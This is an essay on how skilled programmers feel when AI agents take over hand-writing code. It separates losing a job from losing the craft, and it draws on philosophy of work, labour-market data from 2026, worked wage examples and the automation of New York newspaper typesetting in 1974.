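# How skilled technical workers feel about AI taking over their work, and why economic reassurance often does not answer them

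## Losing a job and losing the work

AI systems now write code, prove theorems and draft documents. Among people who trained for years to do these things, some fear losing their jobs and some are glad to get more done. Others expect to stay employed but are unhappy because they valued doing the work. A common response to all of them is economic reassurance, the argument that AI will leave workers employed and paid, or that society can compensate those who lose income. Whether this addresses the last group's unhappiness depends on what they have lost.

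Ilse, an invented programmer, has spent twelve years writing the software that handles card payments for a chain of shops. Last year her company bought an AI coding agent, a program that writes and changes code from written instructions. Ilse now describes a change in ordinary English and the agent writes it. She reads several hundred lines, sends some back, corrects a few by hand and approves the rest. She gets more done than before, her job title is the same, her salary is slightly higher, and nobody plans to dismiss her. But she has stopped looking forward to Mondays, and she cannot point to anything that an economist would count as a loss.

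Job loss means losing employment, or the pay and security that come with it. Craft loss means losing the hands-on part of the work that a person enjoyed, was good at and took pride in, whether or not the job remains. Ilse has suffered craft loss without job loss. Her work is now supervisory, meaning she directs, checks and corrects what an AI produces instead of producing it herself.

The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, explain how this can happen. They describe a job as a collection of tasks attached to a workplace identity, which can stay the same while the tasks change. They therefore distinguish total replacement, in which a machine takes over every task and the worker usually has to leave, from collaborative displacement, in which a machine takes some of the tasks and people keep their jobs with the boundaries redrawn, as Ilse has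 at her company.

Losing a job and losing the craft are separate, so a person can lose either, both or neither. Some people keep both. In *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft* (2026), a full-time maintainer of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) describes writing the interesting code by hand and giving the repetitive parts to an AI model. Others, like Ilse, keep the job and lose the craft. A real example is Julieta Frade, a front-end developer, who builds the parts of websites that users see. In Significa's *Nostalgia for a job I still have* (2026), she writes that she doesn't fear that everyone will soon lose their jobs, but that she came home from a company meeting asking "what's the point now?" A programmer might lose his job when his employer closes his department, then spend his unpaid days writing a chess program by hand. He has money trouble but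 still has his craft. A translator of technical manuals loses both if she loses her position to machine translation, takes a job at a hotel reception and never translates again.

Trying to avoid one loss can also bring on the other. A programmer who insists on writing everything by hand may look slow beside colleagues who use AI, and so risk losing the job. The open-source maintainer blames the market for this more than the tool, citing the experience of living on grants, with no employer comparing one person's output with another's. The maintainer admits that these are one person's sheltered circumstances, and concedes that a gap in speed between hand and machine would trouble any economic system. Still, the case gives a reason to examine the terms on which people use AI as well as the AI itself.

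### The parts of craft loss

People who mourn their craft miss several different things, and a person can lose one and keep the rest.

The most obvious loss is enjoyment of the activity. Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, says some of his best memories of building software are of being "locked in". In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he describes balancing several ideas while typing them out, then running the program and seeing it work. Psychologists call such absorption flow. Enjoyment is a slightly loose word for it, because some of what people miss was unpleasant at the time. Frade recalls spending three days on a single bug at college. She did not enjoy it and does not miss the frustration, but she misses the depth of attention that the bug required.

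Pride in mastery is different from enjoyment, because a person can be proud of a skill and dislike using it. Orosz remembers how daunting his first real programming class was and how many years of practice followed. He says the resulting skill was easy to prove, since the code either worked or did not. Ilse kept her skill when the agent arrived but lost the occasions for using it. Skill atrophy, the weakening of a skill through lack of practice, may come later.

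Workers can also lose authorship, the knowledge that they made the thing themselves. The programmer Nolan Lawson, in an essay that several other developers have quoted, wrote that programmers will miss the public code repository that says "I made this". Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by four variables: the value of the result, the person's causal contribution to it (which must be more than luck), how much effort, time or training the person committed, and how voluntary that commitment was. Ilse's results are as valuable as before, perhaps more so. Her causal contribution has shrunk because she specifies and checks solutions that she did not find, and she also puts less effort into each one. If her employer requires her to use the agent, her commitment is less voluntary too.

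Danaher and Nyholm regard supervising a machine as the mildest kind of displacement, since the human keeps creative control. But they add that AlphaGo's designers were surprised by the particular moves with which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and were not responsible for them. This matters for Ilse because a supervisor can claim less credit as the system works out more for itself.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) objects that this argument is ambiguous. It may mean only that some achievements disappear, or that automation leaves fewer achievements open to workers overall. He is right that the larger claim needs evidence that automation removes more chances for achievement than it creates, and that the argument provides none. But a new achievement may well go to someone else, or may not be one that Ilse wants, so his objection applies more to society as a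 whole than to her.

Lee Sedol's story is about standing among peers. He had won 18 world titles before AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016. He could still play Go, but in November 2019 he announced his retirement, saying that even as the number one he would not be at the top. Programmers can lose standing less publicly. Frade observes that colleagues and clients used to see easily the gap between what a junior and a senior developer could produce. When someone with two years' experience can produce work that looks on the surface like that of someone with ten, the senior's deeper knowledge still counts, but other people find it harder to see.

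The last part is the future a person trained for. A junior developer who has not yet enjoyed much of the work, or gained mastery to be proud of, may still have expected to become the person others consult about hard problems. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, explains why such a loss is hard to make up for. He is responding to writers such as the economist Daniel Susskind, who hold that work and meaning are linked only because of how people now live, and that people can find meaning elsewhere. Scripter agrees that the link is not a necessary one, but argues that a person builds up meaning over a life, through particular projects and a particular identity. Other worthwhile activities therefore do not replace the one somebody has spent twenty years on. He writes about people whom AI puts out of work, but the argument applies equally to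 someone who keeps their job but loses the future they expected from it.

All of these contribute to professional identity, the part of a person's sense of self that is based on occupation and skill. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one engineer describes going from someone who writes code to someone "who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Frade's colleague Nuno Polónia told her that knowing an algorithm makes no one worth more as a person, and that he would like grieving developers to drop the idea that AI can take away part of their value. She sees wisdom in this, but answers that deciding work should not define you is easier than undoing years of building an identity around it.

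### Why one colleague is pleased and another is not

Suppose Ilse's colleague Pavel, who has the same title and experience and uses the same agent, says he has not had so much fun since he was a student. He may be just as skilled and serious as she is, but the two were getting different things from the same work. Process satisfaction is enjoyment of doing the work, such as writing code or finding a proof. Outcome satisfaction is enjoyment of the result, such as a working program or a settled question. When writing code by hand was the only way to get a working program, Ilse and Pavel got both kinds of satisfaction together and had no reason to ask which kind mattered more to them.

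The web developer Orchard (2026) makes this argument about his whole profession in *Grief and the AI Split*. He says that craft-lovers and "make-it-go" people worked side by side with the same tools and seemed alike until AI gave them a choice. He puts himself in the second group. At seven he learned the programming language BASIC because he wanted to make things happen on the screen, and he moved to a harder language only because BASIC was too slow. He still gets the same satisfaction when something he thought up runs. He grieves too, but for the open web and a changing career landscape, which is closer to worry about losing a job than to grief over losing the craft.

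The groups in his account overlap somewhat. Orchard says the puzzle-solving survived and moved up a level, to architecture and directing the assistant, so he still enjoys much of the process as well as the outcomes. Frade belongs to both groups. At work she cares whether the code is clean, but she does not care what it looks like in a side project with friends, an app that has already been running for weeks and that she thinks would have taken them at least a year without AI.

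The political philosopher Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, helps with such cases by pointing out that people can describe one action at several levels. Ilse is checking a function, and she is also making sure that a shop gets paid. Herzog draws on a psychological theory from the 1980s that people prefer the higher-level description and switch to a lower one when something interrupts them. In one experiment, people who drank coffee from an unwieldy cup weighing about half a kilogram described what they were doing in lower-level terms than people with ordinary cups. Herzog looked for replications of the theory and found nothing either way, so it deserves only modest confidence. It does suggest that a person's reaction may depend on how the AI behaves as well as on temperament. A tool that constantly needs correcting would keep even Pavel focused on the details,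 and he might then enjoy neither the process nor the result.

### What work gives besides pay

Economists can put a price on the non-wage value of work by measuring how much pay a worker would give up to keep a job. Philosophers have tried to say what that value consists of. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog (2016) name four goods: excellence, which covers both developing a skill and what one accomplishes with it; social contribution, or doing something useful to others; community, or doing things with others on relatively free and equal terms; and social recognition, or the regard of others.

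They show with examples that each can be present without the rest. A lonely gravedigger contributes to society without excellence, company or recognition. A team of insurance brokers might develop an honest and useful product, enjoy one another's company and improve their skills, and still get no recognition, because the public thinks badly of insurers. Likewise, Ilse may well contribute more than before, since more shops' payments go through correctly, but she has less chance to achieve excellence.

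Economic reassurance can fail to address the loss of these goods because money cannot buy them and many people want them as parts of a good life that nothing else can replace. The price of a new coat fully compensates a worker who ruins one on the job, but no payment can compensate a worker who can no longer become excellent at anything, in the job or outside it. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that access to these goods is a matter of justice, as the distribution of income is.

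Much of the argument depends on the words "or outside it." They think paid work is special mainly because it takes up so much time that someone with a full-time job and a family has few hours left to become excellent at anything else. They accept that much shorter working hours, or a basic income paid to everyone, would weaken their case. Commenting on Gheaus's blog summary, *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, Tomer Perry doubts that these goods depend on employment even now. He has friends who code for a living, no longer feel that they are improving at it, and put enormous effort into mastering a card game. So a promise of pay and free time answers more of Ilse's complaint than a promise of pay alone. She could write code by hand on Saturdays and get back much of the absorption and some of the mastery. Standing would be harder to recover, as Lee Sedol's retirement suggests,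 because a machine would still be better.

Authorship fits the list of four goods least well. Another reader told Gheaus that a job could supply all four and still not be fulfilling. She agreed, and described the missing good as caring that you are the one doing a thing, not only that it gets done. She and Herzog hesitated to call this a matter of justice, partly because it varies so much from person to person. Authorship may be the main thing many programmers lose.

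### How researchers ask

Most evidence about these feelings comes from questionnaires and interviews. A questionnaire asks everyone the same written questions, usually with fixed answers, so that researchers can count and compare the replies. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares a list of topics but follows up on whatever the person brings up. Interviews reach fewer people and are harder to compare, but they can reveal things the researcher did not think to list. For example, the interviewers for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) asked developers to recall a time of genuine joy while programming, and heard stories that fixed answers could not have captured.

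If a survey asked Ilse and Pavel "Is AI a threat to your job?", both would truthfully answer no and be counted as content. Orchard, who worries about the market for web developers, might answer yes, although he does not miss writing code. The question measures whether people expect to lose their jobs, and people who give either answer can be losing their craft. Rewording it will not help much if it still asks about the job, because some people will take "your job" to mean their employment and others their daily work, and nobody reading the results can tell which.

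To find craft loss, researchers have to ask about the work itself. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, had 202 American workers rate tasks from their own occupations for value, well-being, status and pointlessness. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, had programmers rate 26 statements, such as "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed", on a five-point scale, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The difference between the two ratings can show a loss of absorption whatever the respondent thinks about redundancies, though people who now always use AI have to rate programming without it partly from memory.

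The survey by Mali and colleagues used a self-selected sample, so its respondents may differ from people who did not answer. The researchers e-mailed computer science students at one university and posted in online programming communities, and they received 58 complete responses. They cannot calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. A programmer who is grieving or thrilled has more reason to spend five minutes on such a survey than one who has barely noticed a change. Such a sample can show that a feeling exists and what it is like, but it is a poor guide to how many people have it. Essays like those of Frade, Orosz and Orchard are even further from a random sample, since each writer felt strongly enough to publish.

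## What the economic argument promises and what it omits

Economists who reassure people like Ilse usually argue that when AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of the result or new tasks appear. They expect workers to move to the tasks that AI does not do, so that employment and pay hold up, perhaps after some difficult years. History supports them so far. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800 and fewer than one in fifty do now, yet farm machinery did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

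The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave this reasoning its best-known modern form in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm gives to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers demand for labour. It also makes production cheaper, so customers have more to spend, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New technology also creates tasks in which people start with an advantage, as the computer created the job of programmer. The reassurance relies on these new tasks offsetting automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that they nearly did between 1947 and 1987, when automation cut demand for American labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation cut demand by about 0.70% a year and new tasks raised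 it by only 0.35%.

In this framework Ilse's year looks like a success. An agent took over writing code, and reading and correcting that code became a new task for a person. The model describes how much labour firms want and what they pay for it. It has no term for whether the worker likes the new task as much as the old one, and it did not need one for the questions Acemoglu and Restrepo were asking.

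### Whether demand grows enough

Only the step about demand can be tested with arithmetic. Elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5%.

Suppose a software firm sells 100 features a year and its programmers spend 100 hours on each, or 10,000 hours in all. An AI agent halves the time and cost per feature, and competition forces the firm to halve its price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise by a factor of 2^1.5, to about 283 features. At 50 hours each, these take about 14,100 hours, or 1.41 times as much labour as before. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise only to about 141 features, which take about 7,100 hours, or 0.71 times as much. In general, halving the cost multiplies the labour needed by 2^(elasticity − 1), so an elasticity of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

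The same tool can lead a firm to hire or dismiss people, depending on what the firm sells. A company with a long list of features it could never afford will order more of them when they get cheap, but it will still need only one set of annual accounts if those get cheap too.

The example also assumes that the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. If it keeps half the saving and cuts its price by only 25%, then even at an elasticity of 1.5 it sells about 154 features and needs 7,700 hours. To keep all its programmers busy, it would have to cut the price by about 37%. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on a French central bank survey of some 7,000 firms, conducted between late February and early April. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly, and they foresaw a moderately negative effect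 on employment. These are managers' forecasts, and competition may force prices down anyway, but if prices do not fall, demand will not grow in the way the example assumes. AI had also made tasks cheaper at only some of these firms. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and 31% of the users said they had already seen productivity gains.

Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) give more hopeful evidence in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*. They compared changes at French firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that did not, and found that the adopters' employment and sales rose. Even occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. Employment grew where firms used AI for some purposes, such as computer security, and shrank where they used it for others, such as administrative processes. This supports the demand step at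 those firms, but it does not settle what happens to total employment, because a firm that cuts its prices can also grow by taking customers from rivals, who then shrink. DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, concluded in 2026 that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect because firms have used AI too little and for too short a time.

Even where demand grows enough, the kind of work changes. The firm in the example pays for 14,100 hours instead of 10,000, but its programmers may spend most of that time reading what an agent wrote. An economist can correctly tell them that the firm needs more of them than before, and they may reasonably feel no better.

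### The job market in 2026

The US job market offers the reassurance some support. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). But the rate is an incomplete measure because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. According to the same report, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell as 178,000 people left the workforce. Retirements and tighter immigration have also left fewer people competing for jobs.

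Pay has held up less well. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the average worker's hour bought about 0.7% less than a year before. These figures don't show that AI caused this, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. But a programmer who loses her job cannot easily take one of those, and the reassurance depends on people being able to change jobs.

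National averages can hide trouble in one group, and young workers have attracted the most attention. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

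Employment of young workers declined because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The declines came in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help with a task they still do themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory fairly well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to about 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points,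 which chance alone could explain. The market for new graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. But graduates' knowledge comes largely from textbooks, and AI reproduces that kind of knowledge best, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with the central bank's survey of AI use. *IA générative* (Costa, 2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5% in the least exposed, and puts the shortfall at about 75,000 hires a year. The difference narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).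 Yet *Generative AI* finds no significant difference in employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Part of the explanation is that permanent contracts also ended less often, with a fall of 23% among young people in exposed occupations against 6% elsewhere.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports. Hiring of young people also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. The three countries' studies use different data and rank occupations differently, so they do not strictly contradict one another.

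On this evidence, the economists are mostly right about Ilse, who has twelve years' experience, but their case is weaker for someone who graduated last summer. This matters for the distinction between the two losses, because employment has held up best for experienced workers, who also have the most craft to lose. A frozen job market may make their position worse in a way that doesn't appear in employment figures, since a programmer who dislikes the new way of working has fewer places to find a job where they can work the old way.

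### If AI comes to do nearly every task better

Some forecasters expect that within a few years AI will do nearly every task better than the best people. If they are right, there would be few "tasks that AI does not do", and the reassurance would need a different basis.

The usual economic reassurance is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising even when somebody else is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the same way, people could keep working as long as AI had more valuable uses. But we can't infer much from this principle about what they would earn. Suppose an AI system does in one hour of computing what takes a programmer ten hours. If an hour of computing costs $5, a customer will not pay the programmer more than 50 cents an hour for the same work.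 If demand for other uses pushes the price of computing to $600 an hour, that limit rises to $60. The programmer could find work in both cases but could live on the pay only in the second, which depends on computing staying scarce.

Some tasks would escape this limit because customers want a human to do them. People may keep paying to watch human athletes, and may want a human judge. Checking code is unlikely to be one of these tasks. Supervisory work exists because people still catch things that the AI misses, so if a tool could review its own code better than Ilse can, she would lose the task that the last round of automation gave her.

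People who accept this picture sometimes fall back on the other half of the reassurance, compensation. If AI makes a country much richer, the winners could pay the losers in full and still be ahead. Economists have used this test since the 1930s, but it shows only that such a payment is possible. Whether anyone makes it depends on taxes and elections, and the losers would receive only money.

### A raise that leaves a worker worse off

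Dana, another invented programmer, earns $150,000 and spends most of her day writing code. She would accept a pay cut of up to 15% to keep coding, so she would be equally happy with a coding job at $127,500 or a job without coding at $150,000.

Dana's employer brings in an AI agent, has her review its code instead of writing her own, and raises her pay by 5%, from $150,000 to $157,500. To her, a job without coding is worth the same as a coding job that pays 15% less, so her new job is equivalent to a coding job at $133,875. By that measure she is $16,125 a year worse off, despite the $7,500 raise. To break even, she would have needed about $176,500, a raise of nearly 18%.

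Everything the reassurance promised her has happened. The task got cheaper, the firm kept her, she moved to work the AI could not yet do, and she earns more. Anyone studying payroll records would conclude that she had benefited.

The same calculation can also show a gain. If Pavel dislikes typing out code and would give up 10% of his pay to be rid of it, then he is as well off earning $157,500 with the agent as he would have been earning $175,000 without it. His gain is $25,000 and Dana's loss is about $16,000, so a firm that employs both has made its staff better off on balance. An economist could fairly call the change good, but that would not help Dana unless Pavel shared his gain with her. Craft loss therefore can't be dismissed or assumed in advance, because its size depends on how many workers are like Dana and how much they would pay to avoid it.

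Labour economists have long held that workers accept lower pay for pleasant jobs and demand more for unpleasant ones, and they call the difference in pay a compensating differential. The popular version of the economic argument leaves out the non-wage value of work by equating "you will still have a job and a salary" with "you will be no worse off".

### What people give up for work they like

Dana's 15% is made up, but economists have tried to measure real equivalents. This is difficult because able people tend to get jobs that are both interesting and well paid, so a simple comparison of jobs makes it look as if workers give up no pay for interesting work.

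For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent ones. He asked about all the job offers they had received, including the ones they turned down, so that he could compare offers made to the same person and hold ability constant. Employers that let researchers follow their own questions and publish the results offered the same person roughly a fifth to a quarter less than employers that did not. This pay gap disappeared when he compared offers across different people.

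This is probably the closest parallel to Dana, since the scientists were choosing between versions of one occupation and real salaries were at stake. The parallel is imperfect because publishing builds a reputation that can raise a scientist's later earnings, so part of the pay cut may have been an investment. Not every scientist accepts lower pay in order to publish, either. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach's study of doctoral students about to look for work, found that the students differed widely in how much salary they would give up to be able to publish.

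Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and colleagues studied a broader sample in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*. They repeatedly asked people from a national survey panel to choose between two imaginary jobs that differed in pay and in conditions such as working hours, physical effort, paid leave and freedom to decide how to do the work. From these choices they estimated how much pay people would give up for each condition. Moving from the worst combination of conditions to the best was worth as much as a 56% raise. They also checked that people's stated preferences agreed with the jobs they actually had.

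That total supports the general point that pay is only part of what a job is worth, but the values of the individual parts help Dana less. People valued paid leave and avoiding heavy physical work highly, while freedom to decide how to work and the chance to do something useful for society were each worth only a few percent of pay. The average American in the panel would not give up 15% of pay for control over the work. But the survey covered all occupations and had no question about whether people would rather make something or check it. Someone who spent years learning to program may value coding more than the average worker values autonomy, though nobody has shown how much more.

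In *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (2018), Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier review research of this kind and argue that meaning at work comes from an organisation's mission and from the autonomy, feeling of competence and connection with others that a job gives people. Supervising an agent does not change the mission but may reduce the feeling of competence, which may be why reminding Ilse that the shops still get paid does not cheer her up. Cassar and Meier also stress that many people do not look for meaning in their jobs at all.

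Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid students to assemble Lego figures, a little less for each one, until the student chose to stop. The experimenter put some students' finished figures aside, but took others' apart in front of them and handed back the pieces. Both groups were paid at the same rates, but the first built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. Half an hour of building toys is very different from a career, and an AI agent does not destroy a programmer's work. But the result does show people turning down money for the same physical task because of what happened to the things they made.

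Surveys may understate Dana's loss for another reason. She already had the coding, and in many experiments people ask for more to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it.

### What economists say in reply

Governments have good reason to concentrate on income, because policy can protect it. They can insure people against unemployment, tax the firms that gain, pay for retraining and check whether the money arrived. No ministry could provide absorption in a programming problem, and Ilse and Pavel would want opposite things from it. But income is still not full compensation, and governments already protect more than income by limiting working hours and setting safety rules. German law requires employers to consult elected works councils about new working methods. Firms and unions can also bargain over the terms, though the result depends on what they bargain for, as New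 York's newspaper printers learned after winning a job guarantee in 1974.

Another reply comes from Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that disagreeable trades pay more, with the public executioner as his extreme case. By his reasoning, if people avoid reviewing an agent's code because it is dull, firms will have to raise the pay. But a firm only has to pay enough to attract the last worker it needs. If there are enough people like Pavel, it never has to pay Dana extra for work she dislikes. She could go elsewhere, but only if some employers still want code written by hand. There is little sign of a premium so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations were adjusting through the number of people employed rather than through base pay, which leaves out bonuses and shares.

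AI also removes drudgery, which is a stronger argument than people who mourn their craft sometimes admit. Most jobs contain tasks that no worker would pay to keep. If Dana's agent had taken over only the test scripts and the paperwork, she might have been much better off even without a raise. But firms, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, hand over the tasks that machines do cheaply and well, regardless of which ones workers enjoy. For programmers, that task turned out to be writing code.

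Economists also point out that people adapt. People do adapt to many changes, and Ilse may mind less in three years, but adaptation has limits. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004), who followed some 24,000 Germans for fifteen years, found that people who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life and on average did not fully recover, even after they found work again. Nobody has yet followed people through craft loss for that long. The complaint could also fade simply because the people who remember the old work retire. Their successors would have nothing to miss, and a survey taken then could not distinguish workers who had recovered from workers who had never done the old work.

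The last reply is that people can practise a craft outside paid work. Dana could code on Saturdays, as Ilse could, and get some of it back. But five hours every Saturday is about 250 hours a year, and four hours a day at work gave her around 900. A table can be made at home, but a payment system for a chain of shops needs the shops, so Dana could only work on smaller things.

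## New York newspaper printers, whose jobs were guaranteed in 1974

Economic reassurance is usually a forecast, which workers may not believe, but New York's newspaper printers had theirs in a contract. In 1974 their union let the publishers automate typesetting, the work of turning a reporter's copy into type, and in return the publishers promised the printers they already employed a job for life. That promise should have satisfied any printer who worried only about losing their job.

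### How the printers won the promise

The printers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six, had already shown that it could stop the city's newspapers. In December 1962 its president, Bertram Powers, called a strike over pay, hours and the timing of contracts. It lasted 114 days and, according to Sherman (2012) in *The Long Goodbye*, helped to kill four of the seven papers that stopped printing. Sherman thinks the underlying fight was about computerised typesetting. The Times had hoped to switch to computers in 1964, but in 1965 the papers bargained away their right to new forms of automation (*Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, 2019).

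The title of that article refers to an old union custom in which typesetters took an advertisement that had arrived ready to print, set it again, and then melted down the new type. According to Sherman, such practices cost the owners $1.2 million a year. So although the printers were proud of their craft, they would also do work that nobody used if it kept people employed.

By 1974 the printers had less power. When they struck the Daily News that May, they learned that the paper could print two million copies a day without them. The agreement followed on 29 July. It covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41.

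The publishers won the right to automate completely, and they stopped hiring printers. *Cold Type* (Hochwald 1988) records that the printers kept their jobs for as long as they wanted them but gave up the right to strike, even in support of another union. The job guarantee had no time limit, although TIME described the contract as an eleven-year one. The Times honored the guarantee, and one printer covered by it was still on the payroll when Sherman wrote in 2012.

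### What a Linotype operator did

Until the 1880s, printers picked up metal letters one at a time and arranged them in lines. The Linotype cast a whole line at once. The Library of Congress's *The Linotype* (2022) describes how it worked. When the operator pressed a key, the machine released a small brass mould of that letter from a store overhead, and the mould slid into a row. Once the row was full, the machine poured molten metal against it to make a single bar with the line of text in relief. It then used notches cut in the brass to return each mould to its own slot in the store.

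The machine cast each line, but the operator had to decide where it would end. The journalist Fleischman, who briefly learned the trade at a small Ohio newspaper, calls this an operator's chief skill in *A Linotypist's Notes* (1978). The operator had to watch the copy, the gauge of remaining space and the growing row of moulds together, and judge whether one more word would fit or where to break it. Fleischman jammed the machine, scattered brass over the floor and threw away half a morning's work that he had set to the wrong width. Later in the week his lines began to go up smoothly, and he thought the secret was a steady rhythm, which sounds much like the absorption that programmers describe. His teacher's son had practised for two years on a disconnected keyboard before his father let him use a working one. New York's printers served six-year apprenticeships, which also taught them to fit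 the finished type into pages.

An experienced Linotype operator could cast about 14 lines a minute, while the computers that took over at the Times produced 1,000, according to The Loop (2016). Somebody still had to type the words in, so labour did not fall in proportion to the gain in speed. Even so, the papers would have had to print far more pages to keep every printer busy. Hochwald points out that the Linotype arrived while newspapers were gaining readers, and the union grew stronger with it. By the time computers arrived, readership and advertising were shrinking. Even during the growth of the 1880s, the Linotype displaced tens of thousands of people who set type by hand, according to Fleischman.

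### The composing room after July 1978

The Times cast its last edition in hot metal on the night of 1 July 1978. Hochwald first visited that month and found the remaining operators competing to show her how fast and accurately they could set type. She used written questionnaires, then long semi-structured interviews. The sociologists Rogers and Friedman (1980), whose *Printers face automation* covers the effects of the change on work and retirement, had done research in the composing room before her. On their advice she did not ask management for access, because management could refuse. The printers therefore had no reason to think their employer had sent her.

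The printers had all taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, which they said with scorn had been taught by "typists". Some now typed copy at a keyboard laid out like an ordinary typewriter's. The computer produced columns of text on paper, which printers trimmed and pasted onto a page. This still took a good eye and some judgement, so they did not lose all their craft at once. But they knew that the next generation of software would let editors arrange whole pages themselves.

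The printers' scorn for typists had roots in the nineteenth century, when male printers kept women out of the composing room partly by classing them as unskilled, whatever their experience. For *Brothers* (1983), the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn interviewed London newspaper compositors who were going through the same change, and many of them felt that the new keyboard made their work look like women's work. The printers' standing had rested partly on real mastery and partly on keeping other people out. Losing the standing that came from exclusion also hurt, but it gives them a weaker claim to sympathy.

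Not everyone was unhappy. The old composing room had been hot, noisy and dirty, and some printers were glad to wear ordinary clothes to work. Some saw the computer as another improvement, like the Linotype before it. Others noticed that the improvements weren't made for them, and one said of the new air conditioning that "it's not for us, it's for the machines."

In formal interviews the printers sounded bravely optimistic. Among themselves they joked about how much they resembled the old Linotypes, which were piled behind a partition to be scrapped. Hochwald thought the jokes were probably closer to their true feelings. She may well be right, but jokes can exaggerate, and some of the printers who sounded optimistic may have meant it.

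She concludes that the sharpest break with the past was that nobody needed the printers' labour. There were too many men for the work, which left them idle for much of the working day. They had once talked in the composing room about union affairs and current events, but now they squabbled. She also says that they mourned skills they had put great effort into. In the terms that Gheaus and Herzog use for the goods of work, the guarantee protected the printers' income, but they lost their social contribution and their community. The finding deserves some weight because she came to the composing room with a theory about craft workers losing their skills, which would have predicted a different result.

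It also limits what the case can show about free time. A promise of pay and shorter hours might have let the printers use their skills elsewhere. Instead, they were idle on their employer's time.

### Those who left and those who stayed

David Loeb Weiss, a proofreader at the Times, filmed the last night of hot metal typesetting for his documentary *Farewell, Etaoin Shrdlu*. Open Culture's *The End of an Era* (2015) quotes a printer in the film who says that everything he learned in 26 years is now "locked up in a little box". Someone had chalked on the board that crying would not help. According to People's Graphic Design Archive's *Farewell ETAOIN SHRDLU*, the film includes workers who favoured the change and others who opposed it. It also includes a typesetter who retired that day because he did not want to learn the new process. The film recorded workers on a sentimental night, so it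 cannot show how they felt two years later.

Carl Schlesinger, who operated a Linotype that night and narrates the film, remained active in printing well into his 80s, according to a contributor to the Briar Press printers' forum (*Carl Schlesinger*). He could still enjoy the craft, but he could no longer use a Linotype to bring out a daily newspaper.

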